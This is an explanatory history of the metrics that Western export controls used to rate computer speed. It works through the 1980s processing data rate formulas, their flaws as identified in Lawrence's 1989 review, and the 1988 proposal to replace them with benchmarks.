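# The performance metrics that defined controlled computers, from processing data rate to total processing performance

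## Why export rules needed a number for computer speed

In export control, a performance metric is a formula that turns a computer's technical specifications into a number. Officials compare that number with a limit to decide whether the machine may leave the country without special permission. The United States and its allies have used several such formulas since the Cold War, from the processing data rate of the 1980s to the total processing performance that US rules have applied to AI chips since 2023.

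Computers are dual-use goods, meaning that the same machine can serve civil and military ends. Gong (2025) notes in *Computers for China* that computers played a key role in developing the atomic bomb, and that China in the 1970s wanted them for weather forecasting and oil exploration. Banning all sales would have shut Western manufacturers out of a market they badly wanted, while unrestricted sales would have equipped weapons laboratories. Governments therefore tried to separate fast machines from ordinary ones, which required them to define what counted as fast.

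### COCOM, the Export Administration Regulations and the control threshold

The allies coordinated their controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, until 1994. It began work in January 1950 and had fifteen members by 1953, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979). COCOM was not based on a treaty. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and each member carried them out under its own law. COCOM kept its lists secret, but some members published national lists that were virtually identical to them. It began controlling computers in 1958. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed machine to a communist country needed an exception, which any member could block.

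The US Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods with both civil and military uses. Each kind of controlled good has a numbered entry in the EAR; in the 1980s, computers were entry 1565A. The rules still applied after goods left the country, so a French firm that wanted to resell a licensed American machine had to apply to Washington again.

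A control threshold is the value of a metric at or above which an export needs a licence or gets stricter treatment. In December 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003), the Commerce Department office in charge of the EAR, raised one such threshold from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit then in use). The maker of a computer rated at 100,000 MTOPS, previously above the threshold, could now ship it without a licence to all but embargoed and sanctioned countries.

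A computer that exceeded a threshold was not necessarily banned from export. The 1985 news report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* describes a dispute over a processing data rate of 48 million. Defense Department officials called it a "red line" beyond which sales of mainframes (large central computers) to the Soviet bloc were effectively impossible. Commerce officials agreed that the threshold existed in practice, but considered it only a trigger for closer scrutiny.

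Any performance threshold for export controls rests on assumptions. The study *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* lists several: some military problems cannot be solved without fast computers, or can be solved only in a badly degraded form; countries of concern have the skill to pursue those problems; and the computers have features that make them practical to control. The study then looked for a range of performance in which all these assumptions held. If no such range exists, no metric can make the control work.

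COCOM's workload helps to explain the appeal of a formula. Its members considered 1,087 exception requests in 1977 and refused 31, by the Office of Technology Assessment's count. The value of approved computer exceptions had risen from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million. The procedure allowed 18 days for a decision, a deadline the United States missed more often than any other member, partly because several departments reviewed each case. With a formula, an exporter could calculate a figure from the manufacturer's specification sheet before signing a contract, and settle the easy cases without a meeting in Paris. The figure should also be the same in Bonn and Tokyo, which mattered because COCOM had no power of enforcement and American firms suspected that their competitors were treated more leniently.

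Gong describes a 1975 case in which a US official did cite a speed figure, though an imprecise one. The American firm Burroughs wanted to sell China its B-7700 computer and argued that the machine was no more capable than those already sold to the Soviet Union. A US review board rejected the sale in September because it considered the computer too sophisticated. In December Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that US policy ruled out computers that performed ten million operations per second. However, an operation can be a small or a large piece of work, and the remark doesn't specify which kind he meant.

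### The computing ideas behind the metrics

A computer stores numbers as bits, each 0 or 1. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, and thirty-two bits about 4.3 billion. A machine's word length is the number of bits it handles as one unit. A 16-bit machine can still add two 32-bit numbers, but it needs one addition for the lower halves and another for the upper halves plus any carry. A million additions per second on a 32-bit machine is therefore more work than a million on a 16-bit machine. Every later metric accounts for word length in some way.

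Fixed-point arithmetic keeps the decimal (or binary) point in one place. For example, a payroll program might store every sum in cents, so 12.50 becomes 1250. Floating-point arithmetic stores the digits and the scale separately, as scientific notation does, so the mass of an electron and the mass of a planet fit into the same number of bits with about the same relative precision. Physical simulations usually need that range. Floating-point addition takes more steps because the machine must line up the two scales before it adds. Some computers have circuits for floating-point arithmetic, and others need a series of ordinary instructions, which is much slower.

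A processor works in step with a clock, and the clock time is the length of one tick. At ten million ticks per second, a tick lasts 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If an addition needs four ticks, it takes 400 nanoseconds, and the machine can do 2.5 million additions per second.

A vector processor does more work at the same clock speed when a program repeats one operation over a long row of numbers. Each addition still takes four clock ticks, but a new pair of numbers enters on every tick, as on an assembly line. This saves no time on a single pair, but adding 64 pairs takes 67 ticks instead of 256. The first pair takes four ticks, and each of the other 63 adds one more.

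Designers can also join several processors together. Suppose four processors work on a weather map. With shared memory, all four read and write the same copy of the map, though they may have to wait for access. With separate memory, each holds a quarter of the map and has to message its neighbours to get the values along the edges. Export officials had to decide whether four processors with separate memory were one computer or four, and the answer could greatly change the rating.

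The peak rate is the highest speed the hardware could theoretically reach. A processor that can finish two floating-point operations per tick, at 50 million ticks per second, has a peak rate of 100 million operations per second. If a program leaves it waiting for data three ticks out of four, the measured rate is 25 million. Anyone can calculate the peak rate from a data sheet, but finding the measured rate requires a working machine and a benchmark, a standard program run to measure speed.

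The gap between a computer's peak and actual speed depends heavily on software. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) examined Intel's parallel computers, which the company built largely from ordinary commercial microprocessors. The actual speed depended on how efficiently the system moved data and managed its resources, and they judged the hardware "all but useless" without Intel's own system software. The peak rate is the same with or without that software.

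### A list of features instead of a speed: Hong Kong, 1971

Earlier lists described a powerful computer by a collection of features. One example survives in the strategic-goods regulations of Hong Kong, then a British colony, which the online archive HK Historical Laws reproduces. A digital computer fell within one part of the entry if it had any one of the following:

- circuits for floating-point arithmetic, however slow;
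- a combined bus rate above 10.8 million bits per second;
- internal memory of more than 0.6 million bits, or 75,000 eight-bit bytes;
- external storage beyond any of several limits, such as more than 12 devices, a total transfer rate above 0.7 million bits per second, or a tape drive that ran faster than 75 inches per second or packed more than 800 bits into an inch of track;
- a cathode-ray display, unless its circuits restricted it to characters in fixed formats and simple graphs made from them, or a light gun for drawing on the screen, with a similar exemption.

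The pages with this computer entry are undated, but they belong to the schedule in the *Importation and Exportation (Strategic Commodities) (Amendment of Schedule) Order 1971*. The entry is on pages 26 and 27, and the order's last page, numbered 39, is dated 15 December 1971 and has a note that the order replaces the whole schedule. The amendment history in the 1988 edition of the *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* is consistent with that date, with one notice from 1971 and then none until 1979. The limits may have appeared earlier in COCOM's own lists, which it reviewed in 1967 and 1971 without publishing the results.

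The bus-rate limit was the entry's closest thing to a measure of speed. A bus is a set of wires that carries data between the parts of a computer. The test added the rate of the processor's bus to either the rate of the input/output bus or the total effective rate at which data moved to and from attached equipment, whichever was smaller. For example, if the processor bus carries 10.5 million bits per second, the input/output bus 2 million, and the attached equipment 0.2 million, the sum is 10.7 million, just inside the limit. New equipment that raises the last figure to 0.5 million brings the sum to 11.0 million and puts the computer over the limit, even though the computer calculates no faster.

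The rate at which data moves over the wires limits how fast a computer can do arithmetic, so the test made some sense. But the entry as a whole could not rank two machines. A slow computer with floating-point circuits met the description as well as the fastest one on the market, and so did a modest one with a good graphics screen. In Hong Kong, at least, the limits sorted machines that needed a licence anyway. Another clause covered general-purpose digital computers with as little as 2,048 bits of internal memory, even if they fell below every limit, and the regulations required a licence for everything in the schedule.

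By 1988 the same regulations included a figure for processing speed. The 1988 edition describes one group of civil computers by a "total processing data rate" of at most 6.5 million bits per second and at most 6.2 million bits of storage for the user. The regulations had thus kept a memory limit alongside the new metric, and the American rules of the period also used the processing data rate as one criterion among several. Its definitions had evolved over the previous 15 to 20 years, according to *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They would have begun at about the time of the Hong Kong order, so the two approaches probably overlapped.

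### What a metric has to do

Lawrence thought that the processing data rate should ideally rank computers by their computational capability. This is the basic requirement, because a metric that rates the slower of two machines higher will delay a harmless sale and allow a dangerous one. The ranking also depends on the kind of work measured. Ranking computers by 16-bit additions may not match ranking them by the long floating-point calculations that scientists run.

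Lawrence added that the calculation should also be consistent and predictable from the machine's design. A manufacturer has to know early whether a product will need a licence, and two engineers with the same manual should arrive at the same number. Officials need to check that number without having the computer in front of them. The US definitions of 1987 dealt with this by using instruction times that the manufacturer had certified or openly published.

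Measured speed would often rank computers better than a calculated figure, and *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) proposed using benchmarks instead. But a benchmark requires someone to run an agreed program on a finished machine. In export licensing, the seller wants a low score and has no reason to tune the program well.

The metric should also be hard to evade. Goodman and colleagues observed that the commercial microprocessors of the early 1990s were small enough for tens or hundreds to fit in a suitcase. Buyers could also join several hundred transputers, British microprocessors with built-in communication links, into one system fairly easily. A limit on each box achieves little if the customer can connect ten boxes after delivery. Manufacturers can also design a product to perform just below the limit.

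These demands are difficult to meet all at once. A short formula is easy to check, but its simplicity also makes it easy to design around. Extra clauses can close the gaps, but they give exporters and officials more to disagree about.

### The metrics in order

Composite theoretical performance, measured in MTOPS, replaced the processing data rate in about 1991. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the wider group of states that succeeded COCOM in agreeing common control lists, decided on a new formula to replace it. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the formula into the EAR on 24 April 2006. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, contains the rule. Hong Kong made the same change, and its limit for digital computers went from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 weighted teraflops,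 according to a Legislative Council paper.

Controls on AI chips followed on 7 October 2022. The October 2023 revision is in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

| Date | Metric | Unit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (Hong Kong list) | Combined bus rate, beside limits on memory, storage and displays | Millions of bits per second | Computers |
| 1980s | Processing data rate (PDR) | Millions of bits per second | Computers |
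| About 1991 to 2006 | Composite theoretical performance (CTP) | MTOPS | Computers |
| From April 2006 | Adjusted peak performance (APP) | Weighted teraflops (WT) | Computers |
| October 2022 | Chip processing speed together with data transfer rate | No named unit for speed; gigabytes per second for transfer | AI chips |
| October 2023 | Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density | No named unit; density is per square millimetre | AI chips |

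## How processing data rate was calculated

The processing data rate (PDR) is the number of bits a processor handles in one average instruction, divided by the time that instruction takes. The count covers both the instruction itself and the numbers it works on. If the time is in microseconds (millionths of a second), the rate is in millions of bits per second.

The US definitions were in Advisory Note 16 to entry 1565A of the EAR. Lawrence quotes much of the October 1987 text but gives no numerical weights for the average. The weights are in the 1988 edition of Hong Kong's strategic-goods regulations, in Note 16 to item 1565, available on HK Historical Laws. The American and Hong Kong texts agree almost word for word where they overlap, so American exporters very probably used the same weights.

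### Counting the bits

An instruction such as "add the number at address 5,000" contains a code for the operation and an address in memory. The first step was to find the shortest suitable instruction that allowed "full direct addressing" of the main memory, which meant that its address part was long enough to name any location there. A memory with 65,536 locations needs 16 address bits, and one with about a million needs 20. If the operation code takes 8 bits, the two instructions are 24 and 28 bits long. An exporter needed up to four of these lengths, for addition and multiplication in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic.

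For processors that need several instructions to do the work of one, the exporter counted the instruction length as 16 bits plus the address bits, or 36 bits for a memory with a million locations. Other processors reach a large memory by adding a short address to a starting point held in a base register, a small store inside the processor. For these, the exporter included the bits "necessary to use the base register", a phrase engineers could read in several ways.

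Because the calculation counted address bits, a computer's PDR reflected its memory as well as its arithmetic. Two computers that added at the same speed got different PDRs if one had longer addresses. Bailey and colleagues made this point about the floating-point version of the metric, which estimated the speed of floating-point arithmetic but included factors for other capabilities, such as addressing.

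The second step was to count the bits in an operand, a number that the instruction works on. The exporter used the shortest operand length available on the machine, but at least 16 bits for fixed-point numbers and 30 for floating-point numbers. A computer with both 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic therefore counted as a 32-bit machine. For an 8-bit computer, the exporter counted 16 bits but had to use the time the machine needed for a 16-bit operation. An 8-bit machine can perform that operation only with a subroutine, a short program that replaces an instruction the hardware lacks.

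### Timing the instructions

Execution time was the manufacturer's certified or published time for the fastest suitable instruction under best-case conditions. The instruction and one operand had to be in the "most immediate storage", the memory closest to the processor. In a computer with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, this meant the cache. The other operand was already in the accumulator, where the processor does its arithmetic, and the result stayed there. The exporter left out indexing and indirect operations, which require extra work to find an address.

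Under these conditions the processor never waits for slow memory, so PDR was a kind of peak rate.

When a manufacturer published only a maximum and a minimum time, the exporter added the maximum to twice the minimum and divided by three. For an addition that took between 0.4 and 1.0 microseconds, this gives 0.6, just under the midpoint of 0.7. Processors that fetched several instructions from memory at once needed another average, because an instruction's time could depend on its position in the fetched word. If the machine used a base register, the time also included adding the register's contents to the address.

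Lawrence describes the 1987 US definition as making no reduction for data missing from the cache, but the 1988 Hong Kong text on HK Historical Laws lowered the rating of computers with caches smaller than 64 kilobytes. The Hong Kong calculation used assumed rates for how often the processor would find what it needed in the cache: 95 percent with 32 kilobytes, 90 with 16, 85 with 8 and 75 with 4. If an addition takes 0.2 microseconds from the cache and 0.8 from the slower memory, the time used in the calculation with a 16-kilobyte cache is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 microseconds.

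### The two rates

The exporter combined these figures into a fixed-point rate and a floating-point rate. The larger of the two was the PDR. The fixed-point formula on HK Historical Laws is:

**Fixed-point rate** = (0.85 × bits in an addition instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiplication instruction + 0.55 × bits in an operand) ÷ (0.85 × addition time + 0.15 × multiplication time)

The divisor is the average time per instruction in a program of 85 percent additions and 15 percent multiplications. The first part of the formula gives the average length of those instructions, plus 55 percent of the length of an operand. Its weights add up to 1.55 instead of 1, so Lawrence calls it an "unnormalized" weighted average. The 0.55 may reflect an assumption that about half of all instructions fetch an operand from memory, but the definitions include no explanation.

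The floating-point formula, also on HK Historical Laws, mixes both kinds of arithmetic:

**Floating-point rate** = (0.85 × bits in a fixed-point instruction + 0.15 × bits in a floating-point instruction + 0.40 × bits in a fixed-point operand + 0.15 × bits in a floating-point operand) ÷ (0.85 × fixed-point addition time + 0.09 × floating-point addition time + 0.06 × floating-point multiplication time)

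Despite its name, this rate depends mostly on fixed-point additions, which make up 85 percent of the instructions. The other 15 percent are floating-point operations, with three additions for every two multiplications. Some mixture of the two is reasonable, since even scientific programs use many instructions to count and calculate addresses, but it makes the result hard to interpret as a floating-point speed.

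The definitions also covered processors that lacked some of these instructions. If there was no multiplication instruction, the exporter used the time of the fastest subroutine that did the same job. If a processor had neither addition nor multiplication instructions of one kind, its rate for that kind of arithmetic was zero. For a processor with floating-point instructions only, the floating-point values replaced the fixed-point ones, and the formula became much shorter:

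**Floating-point rate without fixed-point instructions** = (bits in an instruction + 0.55 × bits in an operand) ÷ (0.94 × addition time + 0.06 × multiplication time)

### A worked example

Imagine a minicomputer with these specifications:

| | Fixed-point | Floating-point |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction length | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Shortest operand | 16 bits | 32 bits |
| Addition time | 0.4 microseconds | 1.6 microseconds |
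| Multiplication time | 2.4 microseconds | 2.6 microseconds |

For the fixed-point rate, the number of bits is 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.55 × 16 = 40.8. The time is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 2.4 = 0.70 microseconds. Dividing the bits by the time gives 58.3 million bits per second.

For the floating-point rate, the number of bits is 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.40 × 16 + 0.15 × 32 = 43.2. The time is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 1.6 + 0.06 × 2.6 = 0.64 microseconds. Dividing the bits by the time gives 67.5 million bits per second, which is the minicomputer's PDR because it is the larger rate.

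If the manufacturer doubles the speed of all floating-point arithmetic, the average time falls to 0.49 microseconds and the PDR rises by 31 percent, to 88.2 million. If it instead doubles only the speed of fixed-point addition, the PDR rises by 36 percent, to 91.9 million. A customer who wanted to simulate explosions would much prefer the first machine, even though the second has the higher PDR.

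The rules for missing instructions would apply, for example, to an 8-bit home computer with 16-bit addresses, no floating-point instructions, and subroutines that take 20 microseconds to add two 16-bit numbers and 500 microseconds to multiply them. Each operation takes several instructions, so the instruction length counts as 16 + 16 = 32 bits. With a 16-bit operand, the bits come to 40.8, the same as for the minicomputer. But the average time is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 500 = 92 microseconds, so the PDR is only 0.44 million bits per second.

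A computer like this would have met the speed condition for exemption from US export licensing in 1985. Lachica (1985) reported in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* that the Commerce Department had exempted computers with data-processing rates below 2 million bits per second and memories of no more than 1.15 million bits. The exempted models included the Apple II series and the Radio Shack TRS-80.

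### Machines with more than one processor

A whole machine was rated by its total processing data rate. This was the processor's own processing data rate if the machine had only one, but if it had several, the total depended on whether they had direct access to a common main storage.

Processors that shared memory, even partially, counted as one machine. The exporter took the PDR of the fastest processor in full and added 0.75 times the PDR of each of the others. If two of the minicomputer's processors share memory, their total PDR is 67.5 + 0.75 × 67.5 = 118.1 million bits per second. For four processors, the total is 219.4 million. If one processor has a PDR of 67.5 million and the other 40 million, the total is 67.5 + 0.75 × 40 = 97.5 million.

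The discount accounted for the time processors lose when they compete for the same memory. Bailey and colleagues write that past export evaluations put this loss at 25 percent, though they thought it could be much smaller with well-chosen programs or a cache for each processor.

The PDR rules counted processors with separate memories as separate machines, however closely they worked together. If two of the minicomputer's processors were connected only by a message link, each had a total PDR of 67.5 million. The four processors working on a weather map in the earlier example counted as four computers because their memories were separate.

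The cumulative total processing data rate, which was the sum of all the total PDRs in one transaction, partly made up for this. The two linked processors, if bought together, would have a cumulative rate of 135 million bits per second, more than the 118.1 million of the pair with shared memory. This fits the account by Bailey and colleagues, in which evaluators made no deduction for machines with separate memories. But the cumulative rate could restrict a sale only where a limit referred to it, and Lawrence notes that some decisions under entry 1565A did not use it.

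The Hong Kong text had a further rule for a single central processing unit built from two or more microprocessor chips. The unit's PDR was the sum of the chips' PDRs, excluding chips that only ran the display, the keyboard or the input and output. Two chips rated at 10 million each came to 20 million if they formed one processing unit, but 17.5 million if they were two units with a common memory.

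### From PDR to floating-point speed

PDR has no single conversion to floating-point operations per second, because much of the formula concerns fixed-point addition. The conversion is simplest for a processor with only floating-point instructions. Its average instruction time is the average time of a floating-point operation, so dividing the PDR by the number of bits per instruction gives its speed. With 32-bit instructions and 32-bit operands, that number is 32 + 0.55 × 32 = 49.6, so a PDR of 100 million bits per second corresponds to about 2 million floating-point operations per second.

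The minicomputer in the worked example needs a different conversion. With the formula's mix of three additions for every two multiplications, its average floating-point operation takes 2.0 microseconds, so it performs 0.5 million per second. Its PDR is 67.5 million, so each floating-point operation corresponds to 135 bits of PDR. Its fast fixed-point additions raise the PDR without speeding up floating-point arithmetic. Slower floating-point arithmetic would increase the number of bits per operation further, because the fixed-point rate would keep the PDR at 58.3 million or more.

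These two conversions, about 50 and 135 bits per operation, give a rough idea of how fast a controlled computer was. The table applies them to limits in the 1988 Hong Kong regulations. The limit of 6.5 million, on HK Historical Laws, applies to complete civil computers, as mentioned in the previous section. The others apply to computers inside larger equipment. An "embedded" computer could not feasibly be removed or used for another purpose. An "incorporated" computer was essential to the equipment but could be removed or used for something else.

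| Computer | PDR limit, millions of bits per second | Approximate floating-point speed, millions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Complete civil computer | 6.5 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Each incorporated computer | 15 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Each embedded computer | 43 | 0.32 to 0.87 |
| All embedded computers together | 100 | 0.74 to 2.0 |

A computer that was hard to extract from the larger system was allowed to be nearly three times as fast as one that the buyer could reuse. Either kind could make up no more than 35 percent of the whole system's replacement value, and the exporter had to meet several other conditions. The "red line" of 48 million bits per second in the 1985 dispute over mainframes for the Soviet bloc corresponds to between 0.36 and 0.97 million floating-point operations per second.

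### The supercomputer level

By 1991, US agencies identified supercomputers by floating-point speed rather than PDR. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), the Commerce and State Departments and other agencies were still applying supercomputer controls at 100 million floating-point operations per second (100 megaflops), a level the subpanel considered obsolete. Those controls included special safeguards for supercomputers outside the United States, Canada and Japan. The subpanel referred to PDR in a recommendation about network equipment but gave the supercomputer level in megaflops.

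It is unclear when the agencies adopted that figure. They may have used a PDR for the same purpose earlier in the 1980s, but there is no firm evidence that they did.

The 100-megaflop level was far above the ordinary PDR limits. If a processor has only floating-point instructions, each 32 bits long, and uses 64-bit operands, each operation counts as 32 + 0.55 × 64 = 67.2 bits. At 100 megaflops, its PDR would be 6,720 million bits per second, about 67 times the highest limit in the table. The minicomputer's conversion of 135 bits per operation would give 13,500 million, but a supercomputer's PDR should be nearer the lower figure because its floating-point circuits are fast. For a vector processor, these estimates assume that execution time means the interval between results. If it means the time from start to finish, the PDR is several times lower. The 1987 definitions did not specify which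 was meant.

A computer could be well over the PDR limits and still be much slower than a supercomputer. The minicomputer in the example exceeded the "red line" for sales to the Soviet bloc with a speed of half a megaflop, one two-hundredth of the supercomputer level.

PDR still mattered for the fastest machines. When Bailey and colleagues met in April 1988 to find a replacement for the floating-point rate, they focused on scientific computers, which were usually vector machines.

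In 1991 the definition of a supercomputer switched to the new metric, composite theoretical performance. A White House statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) defined supercomputers as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. That definition lasted until February 1994, when the final rule in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) revised it.

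## Where processing data rate failed, and the 1988 proposal to use benchmarks

By the late 1980s, two people could apply the PDR definitions to the same computer and get different results. The Defense Department tried to settle such disagreements with a *PDR Handbook*, which discussed the definitions and gave six worked examples. It produced a draft for other agencies in September 1986 and a newer one in June 1988. The Commerce Department's export office sponsored a review of the definitions and the handbook. In that review, from February 1989, Lawrence found the definitions inadequate for the technology of the time. They did not seem to give a meaningful result for some common designs.

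### Registers, addresses and mismatched instructions

Besides base registers, many processors have registers for the numbers they are working on. The definitions did not make clear whether these counted as the "most immediate storage" used to time instructions. If the registers did not count, a computer with many registers instead of a cache was rated on the slower timings of its main memory, so its PDR understated its speed. The handbook's examples were inconsistent, since one ignored registers that programs could address directly and another counted the registers that held instructions.

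Whether registers counted as storage could change a rating a great deal. Suppose the minicomputer in the previous section takes 0.1 microseconds to add two numbers in registers and 2.1 to multiply them, against 0.4 and 2.4 when one number comes from memory. Counting registers as storage cuts the average time from 0.70 to 0.40 microseconds and raises the fixed-point rate from 58.3 to 102.0 million bits per second.

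However, the higher figure combines the length of one instruction with the speed of another. An instruction that uses only registers needs no memory address, so it might be only 16 bits long. The length had to come from an instruction that could address all of main memory, and on this machine such an instruction is 32 bits long. But the definitions did not require the exporter to time that same instruction.

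| Instruction used for the length | Instruction used for the time | Fixed-point rate, millions of bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 32 bits | Memory, 0.70 microseconds on average | 58.3 |
| Memory, 32 bits | Registers, 0.40 microseconds on average | 102.0 |
| Registers, 16 bits | Registers, 0.40 microseconds on average | 62.0 |

The handbook always took the length and the time from the same instruction. Lawrence wanted the rules to state how far exporters had to follow this practice.

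Base registers caused a similar problem, because nobody had defined the bits "necessary to use" one. They could be the bits that name the register, the bits it contains, or the whole resulting address. For example, a 20-bit instruction might have an extra 4-bit field to select a 24-bit base register. Counting only the field gives an instruction length of 24 bits, and counting the register's contents as well gives 48. With 16-bit operands, the longer count raises the fixed-point rate by 73 percent.

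The handbook did not settle this. In one of its examples, a program needed 20 address bits to reach all of memory, but the calculation counted only 16 and left out the time for using the base register. This assumed that the data would always be in the same memory segment, which nothing in the example supported. Another example took its instruction lengths from a computer with standard memory and its times from the same computer with expanded memory, which Lawrence called an obvious error.

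### Short operands and logical operations

PDR counted the shortest operands a computer could handle, but many scientific calculations need longer ones. Two processors that have only floating-point instructions and work equally fast on 32-bit numbers would get the same PDR, even if one is just as fast with 64-bit numbers and the other needs a slow subroutine for them.

The rule could lower a computer's rating when its designers added a feature. If a processor has 32-bit instructions and handles only 64-bit floating-point numbers, each operation counts as 67.2 bits. Adding a 32-bit mode that runs at the same speed reduces the count to 49.6 bits, because the shortest operand is now 32 bits long. The PDR falls by 26 percent, although the processor can still do everything it did before. Lawrence suggested that the highest rate over all operand lengths would be a better guide to the capabilities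 that mattered.

Even the length of an operand could be disputed. The handbook described a computer that accepted 16-bit numbers but converted them internally to 32 bits, and gave the operand length as 32. Lawrence thought 16 was equally reasonable. Counting 32 bits instead of 16 would raise the minicomputer's fixed-point rate by 22 percent.

PDR also excluded all work other than arithmetic, such as logical operations, which compare or combine bits without treating them as quantities. For example, AND gives a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1. A manufacturer could double the speed of these operations without changing the PDR. Codebreaking relies heavily on them, and *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) identifies codebreaking as one of the main reasons for controlling fast computers during the Cold War.

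### Several operations at once

Array processors posed a harder problem because the PDR definitions put the instruction and one operand together in the storage nearest the processor. In an array processor, the instruction is in one control unit, which sends it to many processing elements, and each element applies it to operands in its own memory.

It was also unclear whether each element was a central processing unit. Suppose an array has 1,000 elements, each with a PDR of 1 million bits per second if it counts as a processor. Treating them as separate computers would give each a total PDR of 1 million. The rule for shared memory would give the array about 750 million. Simple addition, as in the Hong Kong rule for a processing unit made of several chips, would give 1,000 million. Since the elements work in step and exchange data, Lawrence thought array processors might need their own definition.

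A single processor could also apply one instruction to several pairs of numbers at once, on a much smaller scale. Neither the regulations nor the handbook covered that case.

Other designs raised doubts about timing. Many microprocessors worked with a coprocessor, a second chip that handled floating-point arithmetic. The handbook's rules counted the pair as one processor because both chips followed the same stream of instructions. But some pairs could calculate simultaneously while others had to take turns, and the handbook gave no method for allowing for the difference. In another example, where additions overlapped, Lawrence found that the processor could start its next round earlier than the handbook assumed, which cut the time for an addition by 25 percent. If the same correction applied to every instruction, the rate would rise by a third.

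The rule for several processors also distinguished shared from separate memory, but did not cover computers that gave each processor its own memory and let the others read it directly, with a longer delay. Four of the minicomputer's processors connected this way could be rated as one machine with a PDR of 219.4 million bits per second, or as four machines with 67.5 million each. Lawrence thought officials could decide such cases more easily if the regulations explained the reason for the rule.

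### Sixteen processors allowed and two refused

The limits for China show how the treatment of memory could reverse a licensing decision. In October 1987, Advisory Note 17 to entry 1565A let exporters trade speed for memory. A computer could have a total PDR of up to 155 million bits per second with up to 72 million bits of main memory, or a total PDR of up to 100 million bits per second with up to 134.5 million bits of memory. A machine that met neither pair of limits could not get a licence.

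Lawrence compared two computers built from the same processor, which had a PDR of 88 million bits per second. One was a hypercube of sixteen processors, each with direct links to four others and 8 million bits of its own memory. The other had two processors that shared 80 million bits of memory.

| | Sixteen-processor hypercube | Two processors with shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Total PDR, millions of bits per second | 88 for each processor | 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 |
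| Memory, millions of bits | 16 × 8 = 128 | 80 |
| Within 155 for speed and 72 for memory? | No, too much memory | No, too much memory |
| Within 100 for speed and 134.5 for memory? | Yes | No, too fast |

The limits allowed a licence for the hypercube but not for the pair. The pair would have qualified with 72 million bits of memory, so it failed by 8 million bits, or one megabyte. Yet the hypercube had eight times as many processors and could do far more useful work. Its cumulative total PDR was 16 × 88 = 1,408 million bits per second, but Advisory Note 17 set no limit on that figure.

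Commerce had revised the note by the time Lawrence's review appeared. An undated Tech Monitor report describes a later increase in the limit for China, from 285 million to 550 million bits per second. The limit for the Soviet bloc rose at the same time from 48 million, the "red line" of 1985, to 78 million. Raising the limits did not in itself change how the rules counted linked processors. At 550 million, each of the sixteen processors could have been six times as fast and still met the limit, if the rules still rated them separately.

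Lawrence did not propose a replacement formula and doubted that anyone could easily devise a good single measure. The review recommended that Commerce revise the definitions, or at least state which designs they covered. It described the handbook's examples as a good start but also called for general principles and the reasons behind the rules.

### The four tests of the 1988 committee

Commerce had meanwhile explored the more radical option of running programs on the computers and measuring their speed. Its export office asked the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) whether such benchmarks could replace some of the formulas, and was particularly interested in replacing the floating-point rate. A committee discussed the idea by email for a month and met on 28 April 1988.

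Most of the six members came from laboratories that used supercomputers: David Bailey of NASA's Ames Research Center, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore, Jack Dongarra of Argonne, Ann Hayes of Los Alamos and Michael Heath of Oak Ridge. Gordon Lyon represented the Bureau of Standards. In their report that June, Bailey and colleagues recommended four sets of tests:

- **Toward Peak Performance** was Dongarra's test of solving 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. Manufacturers could choose the method and write the program in code tailored to their machine, but the answer had to be correct. The test ran on the complete system, with all its processors.
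- **VECOPS**, from Los Alamos, timed simple floating-point operations on vectors, which are rows of numbers. One test multiplied two vectors, for example, and another added a constant to every number in a vector. The vectors typically had between 10 and 1,000 elements.
- **Five Livermore kernels** measured scalar speed, meaning speed on one number at a time. The kernels were short extracts in the style of real scientific programs.
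- **LOGICB**, a new test that Bailey wrote, timed logical operations such as AND and OR on vectors of 64-bit words.

The usual way to solve the equations in Toward Peak Performance takes about 670 million floating-point operations, so a computer working at 100 megaflops would finish in just under seven seconds. The test suits fast machines because it consists mostly of long, regular vector operations. The committee expected the results to correlate well with theoretical peak rates. The other tests could reveal weaknesses that would not show up on such a favourable problem.

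Figures from Los Alamos explain why the committee wanted them. Over 64 hours in November 1987, the laboratory had recorded what its four-processor Cray X-MP supercomputer did during normal use:

| Share of operations | Scalar | Vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point | 3% | 28% | 31% |
| Other | 27% | 42% | 69% |

Even on a machine built for floating-point work, more than two-thirds of the operations were other kinds. Logical operations were common in Monte Carlo programs, which use random numbers to simulate processes such as the movement of particles. Scalar operations made up 30 percent of the total but could take a larger share of the running time, because they are slower than vector operations. The measurements covered only one computer over one weekend, but it was doing the kind of work that export officials worried about.

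The vectors were also fairly short. The average floating-point vector had 46 elements, which matters because a vector processor needs time to get started. The committee proposed to summarise each vector test with two numbers, the maximum speed on very long vectors and the length at which the processor reaches half that speed. Together they give an approximate speed for any length:

**Speed on a vector** = maximum speed × vector length ÷ (vector length + half-speed length)

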